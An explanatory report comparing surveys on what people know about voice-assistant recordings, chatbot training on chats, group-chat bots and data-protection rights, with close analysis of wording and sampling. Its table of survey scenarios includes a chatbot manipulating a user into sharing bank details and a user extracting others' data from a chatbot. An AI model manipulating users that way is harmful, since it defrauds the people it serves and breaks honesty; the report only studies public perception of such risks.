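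Concern and protection were loosely related. People who worried more about the manufacturer took more technical and data measures, but worry about contractors, one of the strongest concerns, was not linked to more protection of any kind. People who worried more about the government reviewed and deleted their recordings less. This could be resignation, the belief that protecting one's data would not help, or a product of the statistics, because the seven kinds of worry overlap and the model estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Together, all the factors in the model, including motives for use, internet skills and income, accounted for 23% to 31% of the variation in behaviour.

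### What a voice can reveal

Most of the recordings in the American survey were dull, and participants judged them by their words. But software can also measure a voice's pitch, loudness, speed, hoarseness and hesitations, and use them to estimate facts the speaker never mentioned. In laboratory tests, researchers have estimated a speaker's age with an average error of 4.7 years and detected drunkenness with up to 91% accuracy, though these results may not hold in a noisy kitchen.

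Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022, *Personal information inference from voice recordings*) asked 683 UK adults whether they had known that personal information could be inferred from voice recordings. The survey ran from 4 June to 1 July 2020. A market research company recruited people aged 18 to 69 to match the population's age and gender distribution, but the sample may not be representative in other respects. Only 36% owned a smart speaker, though 95% had a smartphone, so the survey covers the general public more than speaker owners.

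The survey covered eight types of inference:

- geographical origin
- gender and age
- mental health
- physical health
- level of intoxication
- moods and emotions
- sleepiness and fatigue
- personality traits

Participants rated how aware they had been that each of eight types of information could be inferred from voice recordings, from "not at all" to "very". Averaged over the eight types, 67.6% had been not at all or only slightly aware. Awareness was highest for traits that people can often hear in a voice themselves. For gender and age, 48.2% had been at least somewhat aware, compared with 18.7% for mental and physical health. When asked how often they had consciously thought about such inferences, 42.5% said never and 28.4% said rarely.

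People with professional experience in a technical field were only a little more aware. For those who reported much or very much experience, the table shows the share who had been not at all or only slightly aware, again averaged over the eight types.

| Group | Number of people | Not at all or only slightly aware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 683 | 67.6% |
| Computer science | 120 | 49.4% |
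| IT security | 82 | 45.9% |
| Data mining | 60 | 43.1% |

These groups overlap, and the smallest has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the differences among the three fields mean little. More importantly, nearly half of the people with relevant training were largely unaware. A person can work in IT security for years without needing to know what a tone of voice reveals. Younger people were slightly more aware than older ones, but all the personal characteristics the researchers examined together explained less than a fifth of the variation in awareness.

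The true level of awareness may be even lower. Participants watched a short educational video explaining these inferences before they rated their earlier knowledge, and people who have just learned something tend to feel they already knew it. The questionnaire also included no made-up inferences to identify people who say yes to everything.

Someone may know that software can infer illness from a voice without knowing whether Amazon or Google does so. When asked how common it was for companies to draw such inferences, 48.0% of participants were undecided, which was sensible because companies rarely publish their methods.

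### A survey from Croatia

Companies first designed the main voice assistants for English speakers, and most of the research comes from English-speaking countries. *Attitudes and preferences toward the adoption of voice-controlled intelligent personal assistants* (Biloš, Budimir and Kraljević, 2023) surveyed 310 mobile phone users in Croatia between August 2020 and September 2021, when none of the large assistants supported Croatian. It used a convenience sample recruited through social networks and online groups. The respondents were young and well educated, with an average age of about 29, and over 40% had a master's degree. Only 12.9% used an assistant on their phone, though 23.9% owned a smart speaker.

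The questionnaire measured concern and trust, not knowledge, and reused questions from an earlier US survey of 1,160 people. On scales from 1 to 5, average concern about assistants' use of data was 3.58 in Croatia and 3.12 in the US, and average trust in the companies was 2.89 in Croatia and 1.94 in the US. The Croatian respondents were more worried and more trusting. This is unexpected because, within the Croatian sample, people with more trust tended to worry less. Differences in recruitment or translation could explain the result. Most of the Croatian respondents also didn't use voice assistants, and non-users expressed more concern than users.

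Privacy was rarely the main reason for not using an assistant. Of the 260 people who gave a reason in their own words, 56.5% called assistants unnecessary or useless, and 5.4% mentioned privacy. Yet when the same group rated the importance of listed reasons, privacy and security concerns scored 3.0 out of 5. People evidently give privacy more weight when a questionnaire lists it than when they think of reasons themselves.

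### What has changed since these surveys

Some answers that were correct in 2019 would now be wrong. In February 2019, the correct answer for every participant was that the company kept their recordings indefinitely. That is still correct for many Amazon owners, but not for Google owners who have kept the default setting. Google no longer saves Assistant audio unless the owner opts in, according to Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy*, while Amazon still saves recordings by default. After the American fieldwork, Google also began to offer automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, and Amazon let owners delete a day's recordings by voice once they had enabled the feature in the app. Sonos processes commands to its own assistant on the speaker and sends nothing to the cloud.

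Amazon ended on-device speech processing in March 2025. Few owners were directly affected, because Amazon had offered the option only to US users with the device set to English (BGR, *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*). But owners who tell Amazon not to save their recordings now lose personalisation features (Reid, 2025, *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*).

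Amazon said it was focusing on privacy controls that work with generative AI, which relies on its cloud. BGR linked the change to Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on generative AI. Such assistants can hold a conversation, so people may tell them much more than they would when asking for a song. The 2019 surveys covered short commands, so their findings on how sensitive people consider their recordings may not apply. Google also has more rules than before. Comparitech lists Gemini Apps activity alongside Google Assistant activity as a record that owners can delete, so owners who know the rules for one may need to learn those for the other.

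Lawsuits have drawn attention to accidental recording. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its Assistant had recorded private conversations and used them for advertising (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Google denied wrongdoing. The judge gave preliminary approval in March and scheduled the final hearing for 1 October (Bloomberg Tax, *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod*, 2026). Apple had settled a similar case for $95 million in December 2024 (Parameter, *Google Settles Voice Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*).

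In spring 2026 a federal judge in Washington State greatly narrowed a case about secret Alexa recordings. The judge found that Amazon had clearly disclosed that its devices might activate by accident, as Grande (2026) reported in *Amazon Shakes Bulk Of Alexa Users' Secret Recordings Suit*. The users were still trying to revive part of the case in May. Many customers may have been unaware of accidental activation despite the disclosure, but none of the surveys tested whether owners knew about it.

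No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2019 questions with a large sample. Pew Research Center counted smart speakers in February 2026, but its report has no chapter on what owners know about recordings. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026) examined how risky people consider home assistants, depending on where the devices send and share data, but this again measures perception rather than knowledge. The nearest recent evidence on knowledge comes from small interview studies, such as *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), in which none of the older participants was sure who had access to their data. Years of news coverage and lawsuits have probably made more owners aware that companies store recordings. It is much less likely that more owners now know how long their own speaker's maker keeps them, because this varies by brand and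 setting.

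## Surveys of people who use chatbots

Researchers have surveyed chatbot users more recently than smart speaker owners, and have most often asked them about the use of chats to train AI models. In three surveys since 2024, 76%, 47% and 36% of respondents said they knew of this practice, so the results differ on whether most users are aware of it.

### How the three surveys worked

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers recruited through Prolific and did not mention privacy in the study's title or description, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, and 71% had a degree. The survey described ten scenarios and asked participants, yes or no, whether they had "ever thought about this scenario (or a similar one)" before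 the survey. Of the 211, 160 (75.8%) said they had thought about a company using someone's chat history to train and improve its AI models.

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert used Prolific in June and July 2024 to screen 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 gave usable answers to the main questionnaire. Most of it concerned risky habits, such as uploading files from strangers, but one question asked whether the chatbot's parent company uses what people type to build a new version that gives better responses. Of the respondents, 35.8% said yes, 10.5% said no and 53.8% said they didn't know. For ChatGPT, which 93% of them used, the correct answer was yes unless the person had opted out or had a business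 account.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* reports that 53% of 1,944 US adults questioned between 17 and 27 June 2026 did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The article doesn't print the question. The respondents came from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region but no weighting, and they included people who never use chatbots. DuckDuckGo runs a search engine that it promotes as private, and it offers Duck.ai, which gives people anonymous access to other companies' chatbots. The company benefits if readers worry about ordinary chatbots, and its article recommends Duck.ai.

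| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | What counted as aware | Aware of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 UK adults, at least monthly users | Month not given | Had thought about it before | 75.8% |
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 UK adults, at least weekly users | June–July 2024 | Said the company does it | 35.8% |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, users and non-users | June 2026 | Knew that most chatbots do it by default | 47% |

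### Why the figures differ

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. With the formula for the 95% margin of error, the three calculations are:

- Malki and colleagues: 1.96 × √(0.758 × 0.242 / 211) = 5.8 points
- Grosse and Ebert: 1.96 × √(0.358 × 0.642 / 906) = 3.1 points
- DuckDuckGo: 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,944) = 2.2 points

The true figures would then lie in the ranges 70–82%, 33–39% and 45–49%, which don't overlap. The real uncertainty is larger because none of the three samples is random. Even if every margin doubled, the ranges still wouldn't overlap, though the lower two would come close.

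Question wording is a much better explanation. Grosse and Ebert offered "I don't know" as an answer, which 487 people chose, but Malki and colleagues did not. Of the 419 people who gave Grosse and Ebert a definite answer, 324 (77%) said yes, almost the same as the 75.8% in Malki and colleagues' survey.

Excluding people who answered "don't know" only roughly imitates a yes-or-no question, since nobody can be sure how they would have answered. For the figure for all 906 people to reach 75.8%, about 74% of the "don't know" group would have had to say yes when pushed. That is plausible, because people who answered yes or no said yes slightly more often than that. If the undecided had split evenly, the figure would have been 63%, still far above 35.8%.

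The two questions also mean different things. Someone who had wondered whether OpenAI trains on chats but never found out could honestly answer yes to Malki and colleagues and "I don't know" to Grosse and Ebert. The 75.8% may also be too high because of earlier parts of the questionnaire. Malki and colleagues tested their questions on five people and, because some did not know what model training was, added a short definition at the start. Participants then read a list of privacy measures and a list of chatbot features, both of which included opting out of training, and a question about a setting called "Chat history and training". After that, they had to recall whether they had thought about training before.

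Timing explains little of the gap between the two British figures. Malki and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2025, don't give a month for their survey, but their questionnaire lists "Google Gemini/Bard", so it probably dates from after February 2024, when Google renamed Bard. Even if they surveyed people months after Grosse and Ebert did, for timing to explain the gap, awareness would have had to double in about a year and then be much lower in the American survey of 2026. Country doesn't explain the gap either, because both teams surveyed people in the UK and recruited them through the same site.

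Differences between the samples are too small to explain the 40-point gap. About 70% of participants in each British survey had a degree. Grosse and Ebert questioned weekly users, who should, if anything, know more than monthly users. Their participants were older, with 27% aged 55 or over, compared with 12% in the smaller survey. Even if all 160 people in the smaller survey who said they had thought about training were under 55, adjusting its age mix to match the larger survey would lower the 75.8% only to about 63%. Age could therefore explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

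The 11-point gap between Grosse and Ebert's figure and DuckDuckGo's is harder to explain because the surveys took place two years apart, in different countries, and asked different questions. Between the two surveys, Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they objected. DuckDuckGo's American survey also included people who don't use chatbots, which probably lowered its figure. About a third of its respondents who described themselves as active AI users knew none of six other facts about chatbot privacy, compared with 43% of all respondents. American users may therefore know more than the 47% suggests, but the survey can't show whether awareness has risen since 2024.

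Of the three figures, 35.8% comes closest to measuring knowledge in the strict sense, but it may still be too high because some people who said yes were probably guessing. If guessers were as likely to say no as yes, the 95 people who said no would imply about 95 correct guesses among the 324 who said yes. That would leave 229 people, or 25%, who knew. This estimate is rough. General distrust of technology companies would make guessers more likely to say yes, so the true share would be lower. Some of the 95 may have had business accounts, for which no was probably the correct answer, and that would make the true share higher. In the middle of 2024, between a quarter and a third of the UK's weekly chatbot users probably knew that the company trained on what they typed.

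### Fewer people know about the opt-out

Both British teams also asked about the setting that stops training. In Malki and colleagues' smaller survey, 28.9% said they had been aware of it. When Grosse and Ebert asked their larger sample whether opting out was possible, 14.1% said it was, 9.4% said it was not, and 76.5% didn't know. The margins of error are about 6 and 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 28.9% and 14.1% either. Wording probably matters again. Malki and colleagues asked people to tick the features they already knew about, just after asking whether they had ever opted out, so anyone who read the earlier question carefully had just learned that the option existed.

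If the 85 people who said no were guessing, and as many others guessed yes, only 43 of the 906 (about 5%) would have known about the opt-out. That estimate is probably too low, since some people who said no may have believed their answer, but it suggests that 14.1% is nearer to a maximum than a minimum.

The surveys agree more closely on how many people knew about the opt-out relative to how many knew about training. In the larger survey, 324 people knew about training and 128 knew about the opt-out, so at most 40% of those who knew about training also knew how to stop it. In the smaller survey the numbers were 160 and 61, which gives a maximum of 38%. Knowledge of both rose or fell together with the wording. In both surveys, most people who knew about training did not know they could refuse it.

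Participants were more aware of other controls. About half of those in the smaller survey knew they could delete their chat history, and 47% knew they could export it. A delete button is beside the conversations, whereas the training switch is in a settings menu.

### Ten scenarios

Malki and colleagues asked participants whether they had thought about each of their ten scenarios before, whether it was possible, and how concerned they were about it on a five-point scale. The table gives the results, combining the top two points of the scale ("quite" and "very" concerned).

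| Scenario | Possible | Had thought about it | Quite or very concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company trains its models on a user's chats | 99.1% | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| Information stays in the model after the original is deleted | 98.1% | 51.7% | 30.4% |
| A cyberattack leaks chat histories, names and email addresses | 93.8% | 51.7% | 63.0% |
| The authorities use someone's chats as evidence | 93.4% | 46.4% | 29.4% |
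| The company's staff read a user's chats | 91.0% | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| Advertisers buy insights from chats about a health problem | 91.9% | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's data | 68.2% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| A browser extension captures and leaks prompts | 89.1% | 25.1% | 45.0% |
| The chatbot manipulates a user into sharing bank details | 64.0% | 21.3% | 51.7% |
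| Credit agencies buy predictions drawn from budgeting chats | 79.6% | 19.9% | 59.2% |

Most participants thought each of the ten scenarios could happen, and at least 89% thought so for seven of them. But only three scenarios had occurred to more than half of participants, two of them to just 51.7%. If asked what might happen to their chats, many people would probably not think of human review or the police, though they would readily agree that both are possible.

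General suspicion probably explains many of these answers. The survey included no made-up practice to measure that suspicion, but the credit scenario is close to one. Malki and colleagues class it as more speculative, and 79.6% still thought it possible. ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* also tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private.

People can also accept a scenario without seeing its implications. Nearly all respondents agreed that information could stay in a model after someone deleted the original, yet over four in ten of the same respondents expected that deleting their chats would, within days, remove what the model had learned.

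### Human review, the law and leaks

Only 39.8% had thought about staff reading chats. This gap matters the most in practice of those in the table, because human review is harder to avoid than training. DuckDuckGo included human review among its six facts but didn't publish a separate figure for it. Since 43% of its respondents knew none of the six, at most 57% knew about human review, and probably far fewer.

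The other five facts were that courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats (legally compel a company to hand them over), that a lawsuit can make them public, that employers can see chats in work accounts, that deletion settings vary by company, and that free accounts often have weaker privacy than paid ones. Only 25% of the American respondents knew that the authorities could subpoena chats, while 46.4% in the British survey had thought about the authorities using chats as evidence. The gap may come from the questions, because imagining a police investigation is easier than knowing about a legal power. The American sample also included people who had never used a chatbot and had little reason to think about the issue.

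More respondents had considered an ordinary data breach than leaks that depend on how chatbots work. About half had considered a cyberattack on a company's database. A quarter had considered a leak through a browser extension for improving prompts, and a similar share (26.5%) had considered a skilled user extracting other people's data from the chatbot.

Extraction was also one of only two scenarios that fewer than 70% thought possible, yet it follows from one that 98.1% accepted. If a model has kept some of its training text, someone may be able to extract it, and Malki and colleagues cite researchers who recovered names, addresses and social media profiles from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Participants may have had a good reason to doubt the scenario, however, because it described a user obtaining other people's "chat history" as well as personal data, which goes further than recovering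 a few passages that a model has memorised.

### The best-known practice worried people least

More people had thought about training than about any other scenario, but it worried them least. Of those surveyed, 73.9% were not at all concerned or only a little concerned about it, and just 9.0% were quite or very concerned. The fewest people had thought about financial profiling and manipulation by a chatbot, yet these were among the most worrying scenarios. Malki and colleagues see this worry as a reaction to hearing about a risk for the first time. The database leak was an exception, because about half had thought about it and it worried more people than any other scenario.

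How the researchers described the scenarios probably explains much of this. In the training scenario, a company uses chats to "train and improve" its models, with no mention of harm to anyone. The credit scenario ends with damage to the user's credit score, and the leak scenarios end with private data on the internet. People were therefore comparing a routine practice with several bad outcomes. To find out whether training itself worries people less, researchers would have to describe a harm from training too, or leave the harms out of the other scenarios.

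Malki and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people think training means using data to improve an app in some general way, as companies have done for years, and do not connect it with memorisation. The answers are consistent with this, since 42.1% were quite or very concerned about extraction, which is possible only because models train on text. One participant's comment about chatbots, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for", suggests the same shallow understanding.

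Americans seemed to mind training more. DuckDuckGo found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, including 30% who were very uncomfortable. But DuckDuckGo asked people about their own conversations, while the British scenario was about "a user", and being uncomfortable is a lower bar than being quite concerned. The company also has an interest in the result, so its figures need some caution. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat 9% as a fixed level of public worry about training.

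### Age, education and experience

Older and less educated users in the smaller British survey had thought about fewer of the risks, although the evidence is thin. Malki and colleagues report the effect of each characteristic, with the others held constant, as an odds ratio. Participants with only a high school education had an odds ratio of 0.21 for having thought about training, compared with people who had a bachelor's degree. If 80% of graduates had thought about it, their odds would be 4 to 1 (80% divided by 20%), and the odds for the high school group would be 0.21 times that, or 0.84 to 1, which is about 46%.

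Participants over 45 were less likely than those aged 25 to 34 to have thought about the authorities using chats (odds ratio 0.26) or about information staying in a model (0.3). People who used more than one chatbot were more likely to have thought about model training (odds ratio 2.39). Gender made no significant difference to awareness or concern.

Only 20 participants had stopped at high school, and only 59 were 45 or older. The researchers also tested 14 characteristics against ten scenarios, so about seven of the 140 results would look significant by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered. The paper describes only a handful of significant results for whether people had thought about a scenario. Grosse and Ebert's larger survey could have answered the question better, but they used age and education to predict whether people edited personal details out of their prompts, not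 what they knew. The age pattern does agree with the surveys about voice recordings and Google's AI Mode, in which older people also knew less.

### Feeling informed

Some surveys presented as measuring awareness measure something else, such as concern. In *Learning Too Much About Me*, Shome and Yong Wong surveyed 86 students and staff at Georgia Tech, a US university, in April 2024 and concluded that respondents were well aware of the risks of data harvesting. Their main evidence was that over 73% worried that a company could build a profile of them from their queries.

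Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 US chatbot users whether they agreed that they had felt well informed about chatbots' privacy measures and data handling before starting to use them. Respondents tended to disagree, with an average of 2.30 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers recruited through social media, friends and colleagues over four months, which produced a young and highly educated sample. Of the 267 respondents, 61% were under 35 and 225 held at least a bachelor's degree. Users in general may feel even less informed, or they may be more confident because they have heard less about the subject.

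Men scored 0.37 points higher than women, and people who used chatbots several times a day scored 0.81 points higher than the comparison group. Age made no significant difference. Gumusel and colleagues did not test anyone's knowledge, although they describe the higher scores as higher awareness. Frequent users may have learned more, or they may just have grown comfortable with chatbots. In the British survey, gender made no difference to awareness, which suggests that at least some of the gap between men and women is confidence, although the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

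### Bots in group chats

One survey did compare people's confidence with their knowledge, but for a different kind of chatbot. Messaging services such as Discord and Telegram let developers add bots to group conversations, where they remove spam, answer questions, set reminders or run games. A message to a friend in such a group may also reach a bot and the company or hobbyist that runs it. Chou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bot Among Us*, surveyed 374 people through Prolific between 4 and 7 October 2024. Participants could be from any country but had to speak English and have seen or used bots on a messaging service. A check at the start screened out people who thought the questions were about ChatGPT. About two-thirds answered about WhatsApp, 22% about Discord and 11% about Telegram.

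What a bot can read depends on the service. WhatsApp has no official bots for groups, so people run them through ordinary accounts with special software, generally against WhatsApp's rules. These bots can read everything a human member can. By default, a Telegram bot can read only messages that mention it or contain one of its commands, but its developer can switch this limit off. Discord bots are notified of messages but can't read most of them without Discord's approval.

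The researchers asked which messages a bot could access and offered four answers: all messages, including any that people later delete; all except deleted ones; only the ones the bot needs to work; or only those addressed to it. Only 41.7% answered correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right, so if everyone who didn't know guessed, about 22% knew the answer. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers accepted more than one answer on services where the bot's settings vary. Some participants thought a bot sees only what it needs to work. Others, especially on Telegram, thought deleting a message also removes it from the bot, but the bot already has a copy.

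Many also misjudged whether a bot could tell who they were. Only 51% of WhatsApp users knew that a bot could see a sender's username, compared with 86% of Discord users. On both services, fewer than 30% knew that a bot could see other profile information, such as a picture.

Before answering questions about what bots can access, participants rated their own knowledge of the subject. Nearly half (47%) said they were slightly or not at all knowledgeable, and 3.5% said they were extremely knowledgeable. Chou and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the answers, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was −0.06 for which messages a bot can read and 0.08 for details about the sender, and neither differs reliably from zero. For information about the group, such as its list of members, it was 0.15, which is statistically significant but weak. People who felt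 well informed did hardly better than people who felt ignorant, which is a good reason to be careful with the averages from Gumusel and colleagues.

The researchers next told participants what bots on their service could access. The share who agreed that such access would raise their privacy concerns rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 27.1% to 37.5%. These figures exclude Discord users, because the researchers had mistakenly told them that bots can read every message. Like the study of Google's My Activity page, this one had no comparison group. Concern rose here, whereas the Google users were more often reassured. One reason may be that the Google users could delete what they saw, while members of a group often can't remove a bot that somebody else added.

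The survey probably overstates how much people know about group bots. It accepted only people who had noticed one, and a bot that watches for spam may post nothing for weeks. *Bots can Snoop*, an analysis of real conversations by the same team (Chou, Lin and colleagues), found that bots often access far more messages than they need.

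## Opinion polls on whether the law, companies and privacy settings protect people

People may feel safe using a chatbot because they believe the law or a privacy setting protects them, even if they know little about what the company does with their chats. Others may feel unsafe whatever the rules are because they distrust the company. Pollsters have asked about both feelings, but mostly about AI or personal data in general and seldom about a particular service.

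### What the law gives users

The European Union's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entered into force in 2016 and has applied since 2018. According to the European Commission (2026), it lets people find out what data an organisation collects about them, why, and who else receives it. They can also get a copy of the data (the right of access), have it corrected or deleted (the right of erasure), and withdraw their consent. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also lists a right to object to a use of one's data and a right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone.

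A person in Dublin who told ChatGPT about their father's Huntington's disease could ask OpenAI for everything it holds about them, then ask it to delete that conversation and stop training on their other conversations. They can do this by email or online form, without using legal language. According to the European Commission's *Protecting your data and privacy*, the company must respond within one month, and anyone unhappy with the response can complain to the national data protection authority.

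These rights have conditions. Malki and colleagues explain that a company must erase data when it no longer needs it or has lost its legal ground for using it, for example because the person has withdrawn consent. Erasure should cover backups as well as live copies. The right to object matters most where a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" instead of consent, as several chatbot companies do to justify training on chats in Europe. The UK kept almost the same rules when it left the EU.

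The United States has no general federal privacy law. California and other states have passed their own, and California's lets residents ask a company what data it holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. In states without such a law, people depend largely on what companies choose to offer. Federal law protects some kinds of data, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, but it generally doesn't cover what a patient types into an ordinary chatbot account, so a sentence about Huntington's disease has stronger legal protection in a neurologist's notes than in a chat.

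### How many people know their rights

In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, one of the European Commission's polls of people across the EU, 72% of respondents had heard of the GDPR and 40% said they knew what it was, according to a summary of the Commission's *Second report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation*. The share who had heard of it ranged from 92% in Sweden to 59% in Bulgaria. The overall share has risen little since 2020, when a survey found 69%, according to the *GDPR Report 2024* (2024) from FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights.

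In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey of 27,000 people, 73% had heard of at least one of six GDPR rights and 65% had heard of the right of access, according to *First year of application of the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), published by Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD. In the same survey, 60% said they read privacy statements, but only 13% read them in full (European Commission, 2019).

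The most detailed recent figures come from the *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025) by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The polling company Savanta questioned 8,019 adults online between 10 January and 21 February 2025, using quotas and weights to match the online population. It showed them a list of rights and asked whether they had known that they legally held each one.

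| Right | Knew of it in 2024 | Knew of it in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have an organisation delete their data | 46% | 49% |
| Be told when an organisation collects or uses their data | 44% | 48% |
| Limit how an organisation uses their data | 41% | 45% |
| Find out what an organisation holds and get a copy | 36% | 45% |

Overall, 76% knew of at least one of the listed rights, up from 73% a year earlier, and 16% knew of all of them. The ICO changed the wording of the item in the last row of the table between the two surveys. This probably accounts for about half of that item's nine-point rise, since the other three rose by only three or four points.

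The British figure for access (45%) is far below the European one from 2019 (65%), but this is weak evidence that Britons know less. Savanta asked whether people had known that access was their legal right, which is a harder test than asking whether they had heard of it. Savanta's question is still easy to say yes to, because it describes every item on the list as a legal right and the list apparently contained no invented rights.

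Savanta also telephoned 500 people who rarely or never use digital services. Of these, 56% knew of at least one right, compared with 76% of the online sample. Since they make up about 7% of UK adults, including them would lower the national figure only to about 75%. In this group, 47% said they had had to use a computer or smartphone when they didn't want to, up from 37% in 2024, most often for shopping, official documents or banking.

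Some people also use rights without knowing they have them. Of the online adults, 65% had asked an organisation to stop sending them electronic marketing, but only 48% knew that the law entitled them to, so at least 17% had used the right without knowing it was one. Marketing requests also explain why as many as 76% of adults could say they had exercised an information right, since unsubscribing from a shop's emails counts.

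Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters beyond Ireland because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its *Public Attitudes Survey May 2025* (2025) covered 1,034 adults from an online panel between 2 and 9 May. Of these, 9% said they were very knowledgeable about their data protection rights, 40% quite knowledgeable, 43% not that knowledgeable and 7% not at all knowledgeable.

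One Irish question close to the subject of chatbots asked how aware people were that organisations developing or using innovative technologies must comply with data protection requirements. Only 13% were very aware, 41% chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, and 25% chose one of the bottom two. The Commission's commentary mistakenly describes the 41% as people with limited awareness, but its own chart and executive summary show that they are the aware group.

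Many people have also heard of the regulator they can complain to. In Ireland, 68% had heard of the regulator. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, 75% of Poles had heard of a national data protection authority, according to UODO's *Poles have a high awareness of the functioning of the Personal Data* (2024). In the UK, 57% of online adults said they were aware of the ICO, but only 26% said they knew what it does.

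### Confidence in the American government and in companies

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults whether the increased use of AI would make their personal information more or less secure. Pew found that 71% expected it to be less secure, 3% expected it to be more secure, 10% thought AI would make little difference, and 16% were not sure.

Pew also asked how confident people were that the US government would regulate AI effectively and that US companies would develop and use it responsibly.

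| Confidence | In the government | In companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal or quite a bit | 5% | 8% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

Pew found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in companies. This is the best available evidence on American opinion, because Pew's panel is a random sample and the margin of error is 1.6 points. But the questions were about AI as a whole, so respondents could have been thinking of job losses, faked videos or self-driving cars. The answers don't show how many people think the law protects their chats poorly.

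DuckDuckGo asked a narrower question four months later. Only 14% of its American respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, while 39% had no trust in them at all and 48% had none in the US government. These shares are nearly twice the 21% and 26% who told Pew that they had no confidence. Both surveys found less confidence in the government than in the companies. DuckDuckGo's figures may be higher because trusting a company with one's own data is harder than believing that it will develop AI responsibly. Its unweighted sample, drawn from an online panel, may also have contributed. The order of the questions may have mattered too, since the survey covered six unwelcome facts about chat privacy and it is unclear from the article whether people read them before the question about trust.

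Surveys of chatbot users miss many of the people with the least confidence in privacy protections, because they don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center asked the 2,502 non-users in its sample about possible reasons for not using them. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54% and a minor one for 24%, while lack of interest was a major reason for 60%. If the answers are accurate, more than a quarter of all US adults avoid chatbots partly because of privacy concerns. The true share is probably smaller, because Pew listed privacy as a possible reason, and listing it also raised its reported importance in the Croatian survey of voice assistants.

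### Whether people think the present laws are adequate

Outside the United States, pollsters have asked more directly about the law. The largest comparison, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). It found that 43% believed current regulations were adequate and 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to Jersey Finance's summary, *Global Study*.

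The 57% will include some people with no opinion, so not all of them think the laws are inadequate. The question was also about whether the rules make the use of AI safe, which covers much more than privacy. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, advises companies on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in a finding that governance lags behind use.

More people call for more regulation than call the present rules inadequate. In the same study, 70% said that AI needs regulating, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. In the 2026 Eurobarometer on digital policy, 80% thought that the development of AI should be carefully regulated even if this constrains developers, according to the European Commission. A person who likes the GDPR could also hold this view because they think AI needs its own rules.

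Europeans have grown more confident that the EU protects their digital rights. In the 2025 Eurobarometer, 44% said that the EU protects their rights in the digital environment well and 41% said that it does not, according to *Public Perception* by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The share who said "well" reached 51% in February and March 2026, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. The rise is too large to be chance in a survey of this size, but it may not be about personal data, because digital rights also include free expression and the protection of children. Privacy remains a concern, with 39% naming it as a barrier to using AI tools more.

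In the Irish survey, people could choose several statements about what data protection law does for them. Just over half (53%) said it ensures companies use their information responsibly, 47% said it makes their data safer, 19% called it a nuisance because of things like cookie notices, and 20% didn't really know.

The table sets the favourable answers from these polls side by side.

| Source | Place and fieldwork | What people judged | Favourable answers |
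| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026 | Government regulation of AI | 5% (a great deal or quite a bit of confidence) |
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026 | Companies' development and use of AI | 8% (same scale) |
| DuckDuckGo | US, June 2026 | AI companies' protection of data | 14% (mostly or completely trust them) |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 47 countries, from November 2024 | Current regulation of AI | 43% (adequate) |
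| HTN | EU, February–March 2026 | EU protection of digital rights | 51% (protected well) |
| Data Protection Commission | Ireland, May 2025 | Effect of data protection law | 53% (companies use data responsibly) |

The gap between the American and European figures comes partly from the answer scales. Pew offered a middle option, "some" confidence, while Eurobarometer respondents apparently had to choose between "well" and "not well". Counting "some" as favourable raises Pew's figures to 25% for the government and 33% for companies, still far below the European 51%. Europeans were also judging existing laws, whereas Americans were judging how well their government would handle a technology it has no general law for. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects a real difference in confidence, but no survey here asked both publics the same question.

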